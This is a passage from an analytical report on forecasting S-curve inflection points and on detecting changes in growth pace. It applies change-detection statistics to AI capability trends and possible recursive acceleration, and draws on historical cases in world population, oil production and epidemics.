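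Estimates of the ceiling show the same bias. Sandberg and colleagues note that early estimates tend towards twice the current level, which puts the inflection point of a logistic curve at the present. They suggest that twice the current level is a natural guess for someone who knows only that the curve hasn't reached its ceiling.

Marketing researchers had found a similar bias in forecasts of how many people will eventually buy a new product. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) observed that the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of buyers so far. Across twelve innovations, each 10 per cent rise in the number of buyers went with a rise of about 5 per cent in the estimated ceiling. The same drift appeared in simulated data for which their model was exactly right, so a wrong model can't be the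 whole explanation. They attributed the drift to data that were too poor for the number of parameters, and found that making the model more flexible made it worse. In realistic conditions, the estimated ceiling could be 20 per cent too low.

A logistic fit that places the inflection point at about the present is weak evidence that it is there, because such fits often give the same result long before the bend. Other things being equal, the inflection point is also unlikely to be now. On a logistic curve that starts by doubling every year, the rise from 20 to 80 per cent of the ceiling takes only four years, while the approach from very low levels can take decades.

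A better test is to remove the most recent data and fit the curve again. If the estimated inflection point moves back with the cut-off, it reflects where the data end, but if it stays in place as years of new data arrive, it is more likely to be real. Modis's estimated peak drifted towards the present, which is what this bias would produce, although his list of milestones also changed.

A slowdown in growth is stronger evidence than a fitted date, but it doesn't establish that an inflection point is near. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) studies a model of an epidemic under lockdown. Cases first grow exponentially, and the curve then bends downward as people stay at home. Cases go on to peak and fall if the lockdown is strict enough, and otherwise settle into slower exponential growth. The curve bends either way, so the bend alone can't show which is happening. The model,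 fitted to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, gave only a 26 per cent chance that cases would peak under the measures then in force. They peaked around 18 April, after Spain had tightened its lockdown.

Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with complete, error-free data from the growth phase of a simulated epidemic that the lockdown would not control. The fit gave a 97 per cent probability to the correct outcome, but the range of possible case numbers still widened very quickly after the last data point. A slowdown in AI could be equally ambiguous, since capability might be nearing a ceiling or just shifting to slower exponential growth that continues for decades.

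### Why a good fit can belong to the wrong curve

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, found that goodness of fit alone was a poor guide to choosing the right kind of S-curve. They collected 29 models that researchers had recommended for forecasting technology, sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes, and tried to recover the right model from simulated data whose source they knew. It was easier to find a class of plausible models than the best model. Averaging the forecasts of several models tended to do better than relying on any one of them. That is useful for forecasting sales, but averaging does not remove the bias towards the present from the estimated inflection point if every model shares it.

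Tumour growth is another example. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* reports that the logistic and Gompertz curves both match simulated tumour data very well. Both are common S-curves, but the Gompertz curve bends at 37 per cent of its ceiling and the logistic curve at 50 per cent. Neither curve explains what sets the tumour's final size, such as its oxygen supply.

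Fitting the wrong curve can give precise but wrong answers. Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, simulated cells growing in a dish with the damping function 1 − (y/L)² and fitted a logistic curve to the results. The fits looked excellent, but the estimated early growth rate depended on how many cells were in the dish at the start. Starting at a tenth of the ceiling and at half of it gave ranges that didn't overlap, and neither contained the true value. The data covered the whole curve up to the ceiling, so the error came from the assumed shape and not from a lack of late data.

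As a remedy, Browning and colleagues left the shape of the damping function open, assuming only that it is smooth and on average a straight line. The resulting estimates did contain the true growth rate. Forecasters who don't know why growth will slow should probably do the same and accept a wider range of dates.

### How much warning a slowdown gives

Modis's comparison of exponential and logistic growth shows how soon a slowdown could become visible. The exponential that matches a logistic curve at the start is Le^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing it by the logistic gives 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the ceiling reached so far. The exponential is therefore higher by

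p/(1 − p)

of the logistic curve's current value. This is 11 per cent at p = 10 per cent, 15 per cent at p = 13 per cent (where Modis considers the two curves clearly distinct) and 100 per cent at the inflection point. Modis describes these numbers as fractions of the final ceiling, but they are fractions of the current value. At p = 13 per cent the gap is only about 2 per cent of the ceiling.

The curves can be harder to tell apart than these gaps suggest, because an observer doesn't know the original exponential and has to fit one to the data. A fitted exponential can absorb much of the slowdown by starting higher and growing more slowly. For example, the exponential 0.51e^(0.69t) differs from Cook's logistic curve by no more than 2 per cent of the ceiling all the way to the inflection point. Cook's random errors were more than twice that size, so it isn't surprising that his program found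 no ceiling.

If capability follows a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 4.3 months, going from 10 per cent of the ceiling to the inflection point takes ln 9/k, or about 13.6 months, where k is the early growth rate. The doubling time implied by the current growth rate has lengthened only to 4.8 months at the start of this period and reaches 8.6 months by the end. An observer who could measure the first change exactly would have more than a year's warning. If the observer measured a 5 or 15 per cent fall in the growth rate instead of 10, the estimated wait would be 18 or 11 months.

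The larger uncertainty is the shape of the damping function. The table compares four shapes with the same early doubling time of 4.3 months. The third column starts from when the growth rate has fallen by 10 per cent, and the fourth from when capability reaches 10 per cent of its ceiling.

| Damping function | Inflection point, as share of ceiling | Months to inflection point after a 10% slowdown | Months to inflection point from 10% of ceiling |
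|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − √(y/L) | 44% | 36 | 18 |
| 1 − y/L (logistic) | 50% | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 1 − (y/L)² | 58% | 4.7 | 12 |
| min(1, 2 − 2y/L) | 50% | Already passed, 0.6 months ago | 10 |

The same 10 per cent slowdown could therefore mean that the inflection point is three years away or has just happened. Even a perfect measurement of the slowdown would not narrow this down.

### What outside knowledge can supply

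Information from outside the data can make up for much of what the data lack. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide for biologists, warns that poorly determined parameters can spoil predictions beyond the data used for fitting. It recommends measuring something else, improving the model or adding prior knowledge.

The ceiling is the most useful thing to know. In the table's last column, where the observer knows that capability is at 10 per cent of its ceiling, the wait is 10 to 18 months, a much narrower range than in the previous column. Even a rough figure helps if growth is still nearly exponential, because a twofold error in the ceiling moves the estimated inflection point by only about one doubling time. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a tenfold error moves it by about 14 months.

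Knowing the growth rate seems to help less. Sandberg and colleagues 500 times took five noisy readings from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. They count this as an improvement, but they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so someone with no data would have estimated exactly 1.

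People know the ceiling when the quantity is a share of something they can count. No more than 100 per cent of households can own a telephone, and a disease cannot infect more people than there are. But that ceiling may be much higher than the level at which growth stops. In a simple epidemic model, herd immunity begins once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. R₀ is itself uncertain early in an outbreak of a new disease. Knowing only that some limit exists helps even less, as the repeated failures to forecast the peak of world oil production suggest.

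Knowing what will limit growth can also supply a ceiling. Modis estimated one for the number of transistors on a chip, using a forecast by Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named. Moore expected three more generations of chips, each with at most twice as many transistors as the last. The ceiling would therefore be at most eight times the current level, so the current level would be at least 12.5 per cent of the ceiling. The estimate depends on Moore's forecast being right, but he based that forecast on engineering and not on the curve.

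When such knowledge is lacking, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. This corrects for the usual bias but can fail for some curves. If damping sets in late, as with 1 − (y/L)², the early data look almost exponential and a logistic fit can overshoot. A logistic curve matched to this one at a fifth of the ceiling, in both growth rate and how fast that rate is falling, would put the ceiling 2.6 times too high.

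For AI, the ceiling is known for some measures but not for capability in general. An exam has a highest possible score, so a forecaster can estimate when scores will reach their inflection point, though that estimate is more about the exam than the AI. The share of today's paid work that AI could do also cannot exceed 100 per cent. Its inflection point is a better candidate for early estimation, provided that people fix the list of work in advance and can measure how much of it AI can do. Nobody knows which limit would slow general capability first, so data from before its inflection point could not show how far away that point is.

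## How long a change of pace takes to detect

Once a bend has begun, the readings start to contain evidence of it, so the task becomes detecting the bend rather than predicting it. Noise can obscure a real change or look like one, so any rule for announcing a change will sometimes be late and sometimes raise a false alarm. The detection delay is the time between a change and when a test can report it with a stated error rate. It depends on the size of the change, the noise in the readings and the number of false alarms people will tolerate.

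### False alarms and delay

The standard method is the CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps a running score. Each new reading x adds

log(probability of x if the change has happened / probability of x if it has not)

to the score, which returns to zero whenever it would go negative. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, b. Before a change the score hovers near zero, and after one it drifts upwards. Without the return to zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, which the evidence of a real change would first have to cancel.

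Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an example in which the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and their average rises from 0 to 0.1 at reading 500, a shift too small to see by eye. With the threshold b set at 2, the test raised the alarm 60 readings after the change. With b = 1 it would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at reading 112. The delay of 60 was much shorter than the average at b = 2, which is roughly 200 readings.

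In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden formalised the trade-off by asking which rule has the shortest average delay in the worst case, for a chosen average time before a false alarm. He proved that as false alarms become rarer, no rule does appreciably better than Page's. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls this the first optimality result for the problem. A better algorithm therefore can't remove the delay, which comes from the noise in the data.

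For a one-off shift in the average, the delay is about ln(G)/D, where G is the average number of readings between false alarms and D is the average amount each reading adds to the score after the change. Cutting false alarms from one per 100 readings to one per 10,000 therefore doubles the delay.

### A worked example with monthly readings

Unlike a one-off shift, a change of pace has an effect that keeps growing. Suppose capability doubles every four months and someone measures it once a month, so the readings rise by 0.25 doublings a month on average. Each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation, σ, of half a doubling, or two months of progress. The pace then changes abruptly. The observer knows the earlier trend and when any change would have occurred, and only has to decide whether the pace changed.

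If the slope changes by δ, capability is δ away from the old trend after one month, 2δ after two months and mδ after m months. The observer can estimate δ from these gaps, giving the later ones more weight. The standard error of the estimate is

σ/√(1² + 2² + … + m²) ≈ σ√(3/m³)

The observer reports a change if the estimate is more than half of δ. For a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of a miss, this cut-off has to be z = 1.645 standard errors away from both zero and δ. So δ must equal 2z standard errors, which gives

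m = (3σ²(2z)²/δ²)^(1/3)

| Possibilities to tell apart | Difference in slope (doublings per month) | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pace or five times the pace | 1.000 | 2.0 |
| Steady pace or twice the pace | 0.250 | 5.1 |
| Steady pace or a complete stop | 0.250 | 5.1 |
| Steady pace or half the pace | 0.125 | 8.0 |
| Half the pace or a complete stop | 0.125 | 8.0 |
| Steady pace or a 10% slower pace | 0.025 | 23.5 |

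Halving the measurement noise shortens the delay by only 37 per cent, because most of the evidence comes from the last few months before detection, when the gap is widest.

The first row is relevant to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a common danger sign across AI companies: a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the ECI trend for at least three months. With the noise and doubling time assumed here, three months is long enough to confirm such a pace, but capability would by then have grown about 13-fold, compared with 1.7-fold on the old trend. A threshold of twice the trend pace gives an earlier warning but takes longer to confirm.

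An observer who doesn't know the date of the change has to watch continuously. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, adapted CUSUM to changes whose effect varies over time. Their version adds up the evidence separately for each possible starting date and raises an alarm when any of these totals reaches the threshold. The delay is roughly the time that the expected evidence takes to reach that threshold. For a change of slope, the expected evidence after m months is about δ²m³/(6σ²), so the average delay is

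m ≈ (6σ² ln G/δ²)^(1/3)

where G is now in months.

| Average time between false alarms (at least) | Average delay for a complete stop | Average delay for a halving of pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.9 months | 6.2 months |
| 10 years | 4.9 months | 7.7 months |
| 100 years | 5.5 months | 8.8 months |

These delays are averages, so about half of all changes would take longer to detect. The formula is also only approximate for delays this short, but it suggests that watching continuously adds little delay if the observer knows the old trend and the size of the change to look for.

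### Telling a slowdown from a plateau

Five months after the change, the old trend would have added 1.25 doublings, half the pace 0.63 and a plateau none. Each reading has an error of half a doubling, so the latest one alone could easily fit two of the three. If growth has stopped, the observer can rule out the old pace after about five months but needs about eight to rule out half the pace. In between, the observer can tell that growth has slowed but not whether it has stopped.

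No amount of data can prove that growth is exactly zero. It takes nearly two years to distinguish a complete stop from growth at a tenth of the old pace, as long as it takes to detect a 10 per cent slowdown within a steady trend. A claim of a plateau should therefore include an upper limit on growth, such as "less than a quarter of the earlier pace".

An abrupt halving of pace can also look like an inflection point. The amount gained per month falls by half and regains its old level only when capability has doubled, which now takes eight months. During those months, an observer tracking absolute growth would see an earlier peak and might conclude that the curve had passed its inflection point, although growth was still exponential.

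Real S-curves usually bend gradually, which makes the inflection point even harder to recognise. A logistic curve with the same early doubling time of four months is 0.32 doublings below its initial exponential eight months before the inflection point, and one full doubling below it at the inflection point. With the same noise, an observer who knew that exponential and only had to choose between it and this particular logistic could report a slowdown about a month before the inflection point.

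As with an epidemic under lockdown, the slowdown alone would not show that an inflection point was coming, because growth might instead settle at half its early rate and continue. If the logistic and this slower exponential are identical until the inflection point, they differ by 0.09 doublings four months after it and by 0.32 after eight. Telling them apart takes 14 months from that point, by which time the logistic has reached 92 per cent of its ceiling. In this example, an observer could detect the slowdown roughly on time but could confirm the inflection point only when growth was nearly over.

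### Why real delays are longer

The worked example assumes that the observer knows the old trend exactly, but in practice people have to estimate it from a limited record. If m₀ is the delay with a known trend and M is the number of months for which the old pace had held, the delay becomes

1/m = 1/m₀ − 1/M

For a halving of pace, m₀ is 8 months. With only two years of steady growth beforehand, the delay rises to 12 months, and with only one year it rises to 24. If the old pace lasted eight months or less, no amount of later data would be enough to detect the change at these error rates, because the old pace itself would be too uncertain. This matters for AI because the pace may change again before anyone has measured it well.

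A single exceptional model can also look like a lasting change of pace if it raises capability in a jump but leaves the later pace unchanged. To rule this out, the observer must ignore the jump and rely on the slope of the readings that follow, which makes the delay about 1.59 times as long. Confirming a doubled pace then takes 8 months, and confirming a halved one takes nearly 13. For the proposed danger sign of five times the trend, excluding a jump takes four monthly readings, as three are not quite enough.

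Readings are often less frequent than once a month. With one reading a quarter and the same noise in each, detecting a halving of the pace takes 12 months.

Errors may also persist from one reading to the next, as when several models in a row happen to suit the same tests. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, Lai showed in 1998 that CUSUM remains close to optimal for many kinds of dependent data. But the test has to allow for the dependence, and the evidence builds up more slowly. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, detecting a halving takes about 10 months instead of 8.

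Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested detection on simulated data that was closer to real AI data. They simulated successive models whose capability suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times as fast, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and estimated capability from the scores alone, as the ECI does. They then fitted two joined straight lines to the estimates for the best models, placing the break at the date that fit best, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor.

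With moderate noise, this method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, compared with five months in the worked example, but it also raises far more false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

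In their simulations, raising the noise eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long, close to the factor of 8^(2/3), or 4, that the formula for m predicts. The size of the acceleration made little difference, whereas the formula predicts that a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a twofold one. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on real data in late 2025, it detected the acceleration of 2024, dating it to April and estimating it at 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold change they were looking for.

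### Detecting an acceleration that feeds on itself

So far the pace has changed once and then stayed constant. If AI helps to build better AI, the pace could keep rising, which would limit the time available to detect the change. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how much of that time the test takes.

In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each multiplies capability, A, by 1 + h. The average number of improvements per month is proportional to A^ε. If ε is zero, improvements arrive at a constant average rate and growth is exponential. If ε is positive, each improvement shortens the average wait for the next, and capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which they call the explosion. They use ε = 0.39, from a 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues.

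Suppose that each improvement doubles capability and that the first takes 4.5 months on average. Each later wait is on average 2^(−0.39), or 76 per cent, as long as the one before: 3.4 months, then 2.6, and so on. The total is

4.5/(1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months

Because the waits are random, the explosion could come much earlier or later, with a 90 per cent range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. As it approaches, the uncertainty stays just as large relative to the time left, even for an observer who knows every parameter. The expected time remaining is always 4.2 times the current average wait. To have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time, a response that takes twelve months has to start while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double. In this example, capability already doubles faster than that at the outset.

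The observer in the model has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a constant rate or speeding up. After each improvement, the logarithm of the arrival rate goes up by ℓ = ε ln(1 + h). For a 5 per cent chance of each kind of error, and when ℓ is small, the number of improvements the observer must see is about

n* ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

This is the formula from the worked example, with improvements in place of months, ℓ in place of δ, and σ equal to 1. In both cases the departure from the old pattern grows steadily, so the evidence grows with the cube of the number of months or improvements.

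The table gives exact values of n* and what has happened by then, on average, if an explosion is under way.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Months elapsed | Months left | Share of expected time left | Growth in capability so far | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 60% | 3.6-fold | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 33% | 17-fold | 3 times |
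| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 9% | 512-fold | 11 times |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 1% | 100,000-fold | 89 times |

The size of the steps therefore determines whether detection comes in time to be useful. If progress comes in many small improvements, the observer has many waiting times to compare, and the acceleration becomes clear before the pace has doubled. If progress comes in doublings, the pace passes twice its starting value after the third doubling, but the test can't confirm the rise until the ninth. Li and colleagues point out that the size of a step has no direct counterpart in real data, so nobody knows which row of the table applies to AI.

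The test also makes detection easier by assuming that the observer knows the original rate of improvement, the value of ℓ if there is an acceleration, and when the acceleration would have started, and decides only once, after a fixed number of improvements. Checking after every improvement would create more chances for a false alarm, so it would need a stricter threshold. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that an observer who doesn't know the original rate needs about 1.59 times as many improvements. With doublings, that would mean about 14 instead of 9, leaving about 2 per cent of the expected time. If ℓ could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements would be enough.

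Real observers also can't count improvements as neatly as the calculation assumes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Some of the manuscripts in such a count may be wrong or may never help to build better AI. The limit calculated here applies only to what anyone can learn from the timing of improvements. People at an AI company could have other evidence, such as direct measurements of how much research work AI is doing, and that might reveal an acceleration sooner.

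### Whether faster-than-exponential growth heads for infinity

A test can detect a rising pace without showing whether growth is heading for infinity. According to Ord, whether it is depends on the generation time, which is the time needed for one pass through the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI.

Capability can reach infinity by a given date only if the loop runs infinitely many times before then, because each cycle adds a finite amount. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit in, so the cycle times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Capability must also grow without limit over the cycles, though adding the same fixed amount each time would be enough.

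The doubling time does not reveal which kind of growth is under way. The table compares two feedback loops.

| Cycle | Loop A: length | Loop A: doublings gained | Loop B: length | Loop B: doublings gained | Doubling time in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 1 | 6 months | 1 | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 2 | 3 months | 1 | 3 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 4 | 1.5 months | 1 | 1.5 months |
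| 4 | 6 months | 8 | 0.75 months | 1 | 0.75 months |

If these patterns continue, loop B reaches infinity after 12 months and loop A never does. An observer who knew only the doubling time in each cycle could not tell them apart, but one who also knew how long each cycle took could do so from the second cycle on.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to a non-random version of their model. If every improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it can speed up research, capability never becomes infinite, however short the delay. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months, the number of doublings achieved so far itself doubles about every 6.4 months.

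Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. But AI improves through several feedback loops that run at different speeds. AI can improve the software around a model within seconds, a better pretraining method takes months to yield results, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of gains quickly if the slower ones didn't keep up.

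Even a perfect record of past generation times can't prove that capability will reach infinity, because that depends on every future cycle. Suppose the nth cycle takes 6/n months. The cycles keep getting shorter, but their sum has no limit, so capability stays finite at every date. If the nth cycle instead takes 6/n^1.01 months, the sum is finite and capability can reach infinity after about 50 years. Even at the hundredth cycle, the two sequences differ by less than 5 per cent, which would be hard to detect in real measurements.

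Knowing the minimum length of a cycle would be more decisive. If engineers showed that training and testing a new model always takes at least, say, a week, growth through that loop could not reach infinity, whatever the recent trend. Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. On the path Ord sketches, each cycle multiplies capability by a constant factor, so growth settles into a faster exponential because cycles can't keep getting shorter. If each cycle only added a constant amount, growth would approach a straight line.

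The choice of capability measure matters less here than for the inflection point, because if a measure goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, on the same date. But some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. The average time between a system's mistakes on a set of tasks, for example, becomes infinite if its reliability on them reaches 100 per cent. Ord warns that METR's time horizon is a similar measure. It could go to infinity while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test, so a steep rise in the time horizon would be weak evidence of an explosion unless generation times were also collapsing.

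## How past bends were recognised in population, oil, epidemics and computing

World population followed a hyperbola for many centuries and then left it, so it is a good test of how quickly people notice a bend. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the population between the time of Christ and 1958. This formula fitted them with a typical error of 7 per cent:

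N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. N becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, which gives a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the opposite for people, because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself. On their curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the date when the population would become infinite.

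The authors probably did not expect this to happen. Their subtitle gives the date only for a population that grows "as it has grown in the last two millenia", and they called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold families to just over two children. The fitted date also had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, also reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and could not determine what he intended. Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, defended the article in print and never admitted to joking. The formula is therefore more useful for testing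 hyperbolic extrapolation than for judging its authors.

### When population left the curve

The table compares the formula with figures from Smil (1998, in *Global Population*), Smil (1999), the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* and the research site Our World in Data.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
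|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 1985 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 | 42% | 0.9% |

Even if the final date moves to the end of its margin of error, in 2032, the formula still gives about 23 billion people for 2024, which is far too high.

Population growth fell below the rate the hyperbola required in the mid-1970s, but the total was already above the curve, so a comparison of totals would have shown population ahead for nearly twenty more years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994, and MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter only around 1993. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says that population left the hyperbola in 1961, while Korotayev puts the date at 1973. These dates span more than thirty years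 largely because they mark different events. Alexander's is close to when the growth rate peaked, Korotayev's to when growth became too slow for the curve, and MacEachern's to when the total fell below it.

Von Foerster and colleagues calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date of the singularity from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne would have been right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the margin was about 10 years. The prediction had become steadily more precise for over a thousand years, but this was no evidence that the curve would continue, and the population growth rate peaked within a decade of the paper.

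The biological limit on population growth would have been more useful. Alexander points out that population cannot double more than once per generation, even with unlimited resources. If a generation takes 25 years, hyperbolic growth had to end by about 1977, when it would have required a doubling every 25 years. Alexander's limit is too strict, since couples can raise more than four children, but allowing the population to triple each generation only moves the date to about 1995. Ord makes the same argument about the minimum length of a feedback cycle, and anyone could have made it in 1960. It gives the latest date for the bend, but the bend came because people chose to have fewer children, which Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for.

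### Recognising two peaks in population growth

The proportional growth rate of world population peaked in 1963, at 2.3 per cent, according to Our World in Data. An older edition of the same page put the peak in 1968, at 2.1 per cent. The date moved by five years because statisticians revised the figures, so even half a century of later data had not settled it.

At least one demographer expected the slowdown early. In the late 1960s, Bogue's *The End of the Population Explosion* predicted that the population crisis would be largely over by 2000. Bogue based this on the progress of birth-control programmes rather than on the population curve. But the better-known book of those years, Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), warned of runaway growth.

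In late 1978, ten to fifteen years after the growth rate peaked, the US Census Bureau reported that world population growth had slowed. Time's *The growth slows* called the change slight but important, and apparently the first reversal of its kind since the Industrial Revolution. By 1980 the Bureau had a clearer figure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (5)*, average growth had fallen from 1.9 per cent a year in the first half of the 1970s to 1.7 per cent in the second.

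Poor data explain much of the delay. In the mid-1970s, estimates of China's yearly population increase ranged from 7 million to 22 million. The 15 million gap was about 0.4 per cent of the world's population, while the world growth rate fell by only about 0.3 percentage points between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, so uncertainty about China alone was enough to hide the bend.

The yearly increase in the number of people peaked later, because a falling percentage applied to a growing population. This second peak is the inflection point of the population curve. Smil (1998) puts it in the late 1980s, at 87 million people a year. In 1991, after this peak, the UN's main forecast was for an increase of 100 million a year by 1995 and more after that. The UN had assumed growth of 1.73 per cent a year in the first half of the 1990s. It cut this figure to 1.57 per cent in 1994 and to 1.48 per cent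 in its 1996 revision, which finally showed that the yearly increase was falling. National Catholic Register's *The New Population Problem* said at the time that demographers had been watching growth rates decline for twenty years, and that the new development was in the actual numbers of people.

Demographers, who were already watching the growth rate fall, took somewhat less than ten years to recognise the inflection point. The UN's error in 1991 was about a quarter of a percentage point, enough to turn a falling yearly increase into a rising one. The peak was also very flat. Smil expected the increase to stay near 80 million a year for at least another fifteen years, and the older edition of the Our World in Data page still gave 82 million. The current figure is 69 million.

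Smil (1999) notes that both peaks passed with little public attention, and that wars and the collapse of the Soviet Union overshadowed the second. He considered it highly probable that population was past the midpoint of its S-curve, but thought that nobody could predict its final size with much certainty. In 1998 he had put it between 7.5 and 11 billion.

The ceiling has remained uncertain since then. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports that the UN's 2019 projection had population at 10.9 billion in 2100 and still rising. The UN's 2022 projection was the first to show a peak this century, at 10.4 billion in 2086, and its 2024 projection moved the peak to just under 10.3 billion in 2084. Over about ten years, the UN raised its estimate of the chance that growth will end this century from 30 to 80 per cent. Demographers were therefore confident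 about the inflection point decades before they were confident about a plateau.

A logistic curve bends at half its ceiling, and a ceiling of 10.3 billion is about twice the population of the late 1980s. Someone who guessed then that the population would eventually double would have been about right. The same guess in 1965 would have given 6.6 billion, which is too low, and the population totals alone gave no way to tell which year's guess would be right.

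Modis shows how much a fitted S-curve depends on the spacing of the data. A curve fitted to population from 1900 to 2009 levels off during this century. When Modis fitted one to the years 0 to 2000 in steps of fifty years, it levelled off at 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, because the slowdown does not show up at fifty-year intervals.

### Oil in the United States and the world

A country's yearly oil production is the growth in the total it has extracted so far. A peak in yearly production is therefore the inflection point of that total.

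In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast when this peak would come in the United States. He drew bell-shaped curves of yearly output whose areas matched estimates of how much oil the country would ever produce. A total of 150 billion barrels put the peak at about 1965, and 200 billion put it at about 1970. Raising this ceiling by a third delayed the forecast peak by only five years, as one would expect if doubling the ceiling adds a delay of about one doubling time.

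Output did peak in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day. By the mid-1970s, after several years of decline, most specialists accepted that Hubbert had been right. His forecast relied heavily on a geological estimate of the ceiling, because the curve had only slightly departed from an exponential when he made it. Modis finds that an exponential fits the cumulative total about as well as an S-curve up to 1951, and steadily worse after that.

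US oil output fell to about half its 1970 peak by 2008, but it recovered as companies learned to extract oil from shale, and it passed the old record in 2018. An analyst in 2005 had 35 years of data from after the peak and a sound explanation for it, but would still have been wrong to say that output would never be so high again. Modis's S-curve for US oil, published in 2012, shows the process as nearly complete, although the recovery had already begun. Such a recovery is hard to see in a cumulative total, because a few years of extra output hardly change the curve's shape.

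Forecasts of a world peak have a much worse record. Sandberg and colleagues report that Hubbert placed it between 1985 and 2000. They also plot a long series of later forecasts, many of which placed the peak within a few years, while output kept rising. Not all of these came from fitting S-curves. The forecasters had plenty of data and could safely assume that the oil in the ground is finite, but the ceiling that matters is how much oil people will find worth extracting, and that rises with the price of oil and with better methods. Decades after the American peak, the same two factors pushed American output above it.

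### Turning points in epidemics

During an epidemic, new figures arrive every day, which should make a bend easier to see than in population data, but epidemics also grow so quickly that a small error in the timing of the peak becomes a large error in its height. If cases double every three days, a peak that comes six days later than forecast is about four times as high. Castro and colleagues showed for Spain that it may not even be possible to tell from growth-phase data whether existing restrictions are strict enough to produce a peak.

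Sandberg and colleagues describe several failures of S-curve forecasts during COVID-19. S-curves fitted the Chinese outbreaks well in retrospect. In April 2020 a data scientist fitted one to American cases, and the match was excellent at first but then broke down. A peer-reviewed paper published that July predicted a peak in late October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. Confirmed cases passed that total before the end of July and were at least ten times as high when Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021. Some early forecasters who allowed for the known problems of fitting S-curves were also over-optimistic.

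Sandberg and colleagues attribute part of the error to government failures and to second and third waves that the models left out. Such waves make the inflection point especially hard to recognise. Health officials could usually tell from daily counts within a few weeks that a wave had peaked, but not whether a larger one would follow, as it often did. Cumulative cases followed a series of S-curves, each with its own inflection point, and the peak of one wave was little guide to the end of the series.

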